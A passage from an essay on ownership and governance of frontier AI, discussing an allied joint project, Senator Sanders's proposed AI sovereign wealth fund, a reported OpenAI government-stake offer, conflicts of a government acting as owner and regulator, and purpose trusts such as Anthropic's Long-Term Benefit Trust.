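The main safeguard against misuse is that more people would know what the project was doing. Allies and companies would have to agree on terms, share information about training runs and stay willing to take part. An American president would find it harder to prepare a secret attack with the system than with a purely national one.

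The allies would have no vote, however. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting them, because under majority voting they could outvote it on US security. Their power would come from the threat to leave with their money, engineers and chip supplies. That threat is credible at the start, since the Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC. It would weaken in the plan's later stage, when the project absorbs the remaining private and national efforts and may become the only buyer allowed the most advanced chips. An ally that left then would have no other Western project to join.

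If the allied countries had only one frontier developer, their Herfindahl-Hirschman index for frontier AI would be 10,000, the maximum. The BBC's monopoly was far less dangerous, because listeners could still buy any newspaper and the corporation had no military use. If several developers have to merge for safety, the allies would need binding votes on how the system is used before they gave up their own alternatives.

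### Public shares in AI companies

Some politicians would leave AI companies running but make part of their ownership public. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. According to a summary of the bill, any company with at least $200 million in yearly sales of AI services, AI computing or advanced robotics would make a one-time transfer of half its stock to a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

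Senator Bernie Sanders’s office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, which for about 340 million people comes to

0.05 × $7 trillion / 340 million ≈ $1,030 each

if all the money went to direct payments. AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell stock to raise the money. If it sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake after ten years would be

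50 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30 percent

The payments would thus gradually use up the public's control.

That control would be considerable at first. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares, with instructions to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's finances. The President would nominate them from a bipartisan list that Congress supplied, and no more than four could come from one party. Four people could therefore block any shareholder decision at every large AI company in the country. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies, the President could probably also fire the commissioners. The bill would replace several private centers of control with a single public one, which a later president could use for other purposes.

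The bill could also discourage newcomers. For example, if a startup worth $4 billion passed the threshold of $200 million in sales, its owners would lose half of their stock, or $2 billion, and the company would have to double in value before they recovered. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects in *An End to AI Competition* that the threshold covers far more than the leading firms. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) raises legal objections and fears state control. Roll Call, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), considers passage unlikely while Republicans control Congress.

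OpenAI has offered much less. In early July 2026 it was in preliminary talks about giving the government 5 percent of its stock, and it wanted other developers to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calculates. A yearly payout of 5 percent would give each American

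0.05 × $42.6 billion / 340 million ≈ $6

The sum would be larger if every developer took part, but Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. A deal would probably also need an act of Congress.

### The government as both owner and regulator

When OpenAI made its offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its strongest models widely. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* quotes, warns that a government with a stake may hesitate to act against the company on safety or antitrust. A simple calculation shows the size of the incentive. If a safety order lowered OpenAI's value by 10 percent, or $85 billion, the government would lose

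- $4.3 billion with a 5 percent stake
- $42.6 billion with a 50 percent stake

Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They think companies offer stock because they expect to get back more in favorable policy. They would rather tax AI's energy use and build public models. An energy tax would still give the treasury an interest in the industry's growth but would not tie public money to the share price of particular companies.

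Supporters of public shares argue that the public would gain from AI even if AI replaced many workers, and that a public owner with voting rights could stop a decision that regulators had no power to forbid. Axios reports that the government's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, acquired in August 2025, had risen nearly fivefold by July 2026, though other chip stocks also rose. Fortune (2026) warns that a stake in companies losing billions could amount to a bailout. Senator Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue AI companies, but a fund with trillions of dollars invested in those companies would have strong reasons to lobby for other help for them.

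Existing public wealth funds reduce this conflict by spreading their investments. Alaska invests part of its oil royalties in stocks, bonds and property around the world, and Norway's fund invests only abroad. An AI fund could gradually sell its shares and buy a broad mix of investments. This would keep the income and end the government's stake in any one developer, but it would also give up the votes that Senator Sanders wants. Congress would therefore have to decide whether the fund was mainly for money or control.

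### Purpose trusts

A purpose trust is a legal arrangement that owns assets to pursue a stated aim rather than to enrich named people. *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*, an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, favors such trusts over a large federal stake because of doubts about how the present political system would use that stake. Different trusts could own different AI companies and pursue different aims. Control would then be less concentrated than under one commission, and a change of government would not replace all the trustees at once.

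A trust can control a company without owning half of its value. When the owners of the clothing company Patagonia gave it away in 2022, a purpose trust received all the voting stock, which was only 2 percent of the total stock. Anthropic has a similar Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and have the right to choose a majority of its directors. However, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the arrangement, so it restrains investors only as long as enough of them accept it.

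A stronger trust would need a rule that shareholders could not change alone, perhaps because any change required a court's consent. It would also need a way to choose trustees that kept any president, founder or investor from controlling the choice. Under the Carnegie plan that Congress rejected in 1967, half of a public board would have chosen the other half, and a trust could divide the choice further among courts, universities, unions and customers. But trustees who choose their own successors can become insular, so outsiders would still need the right to sue if the trust abandoned its purpose.
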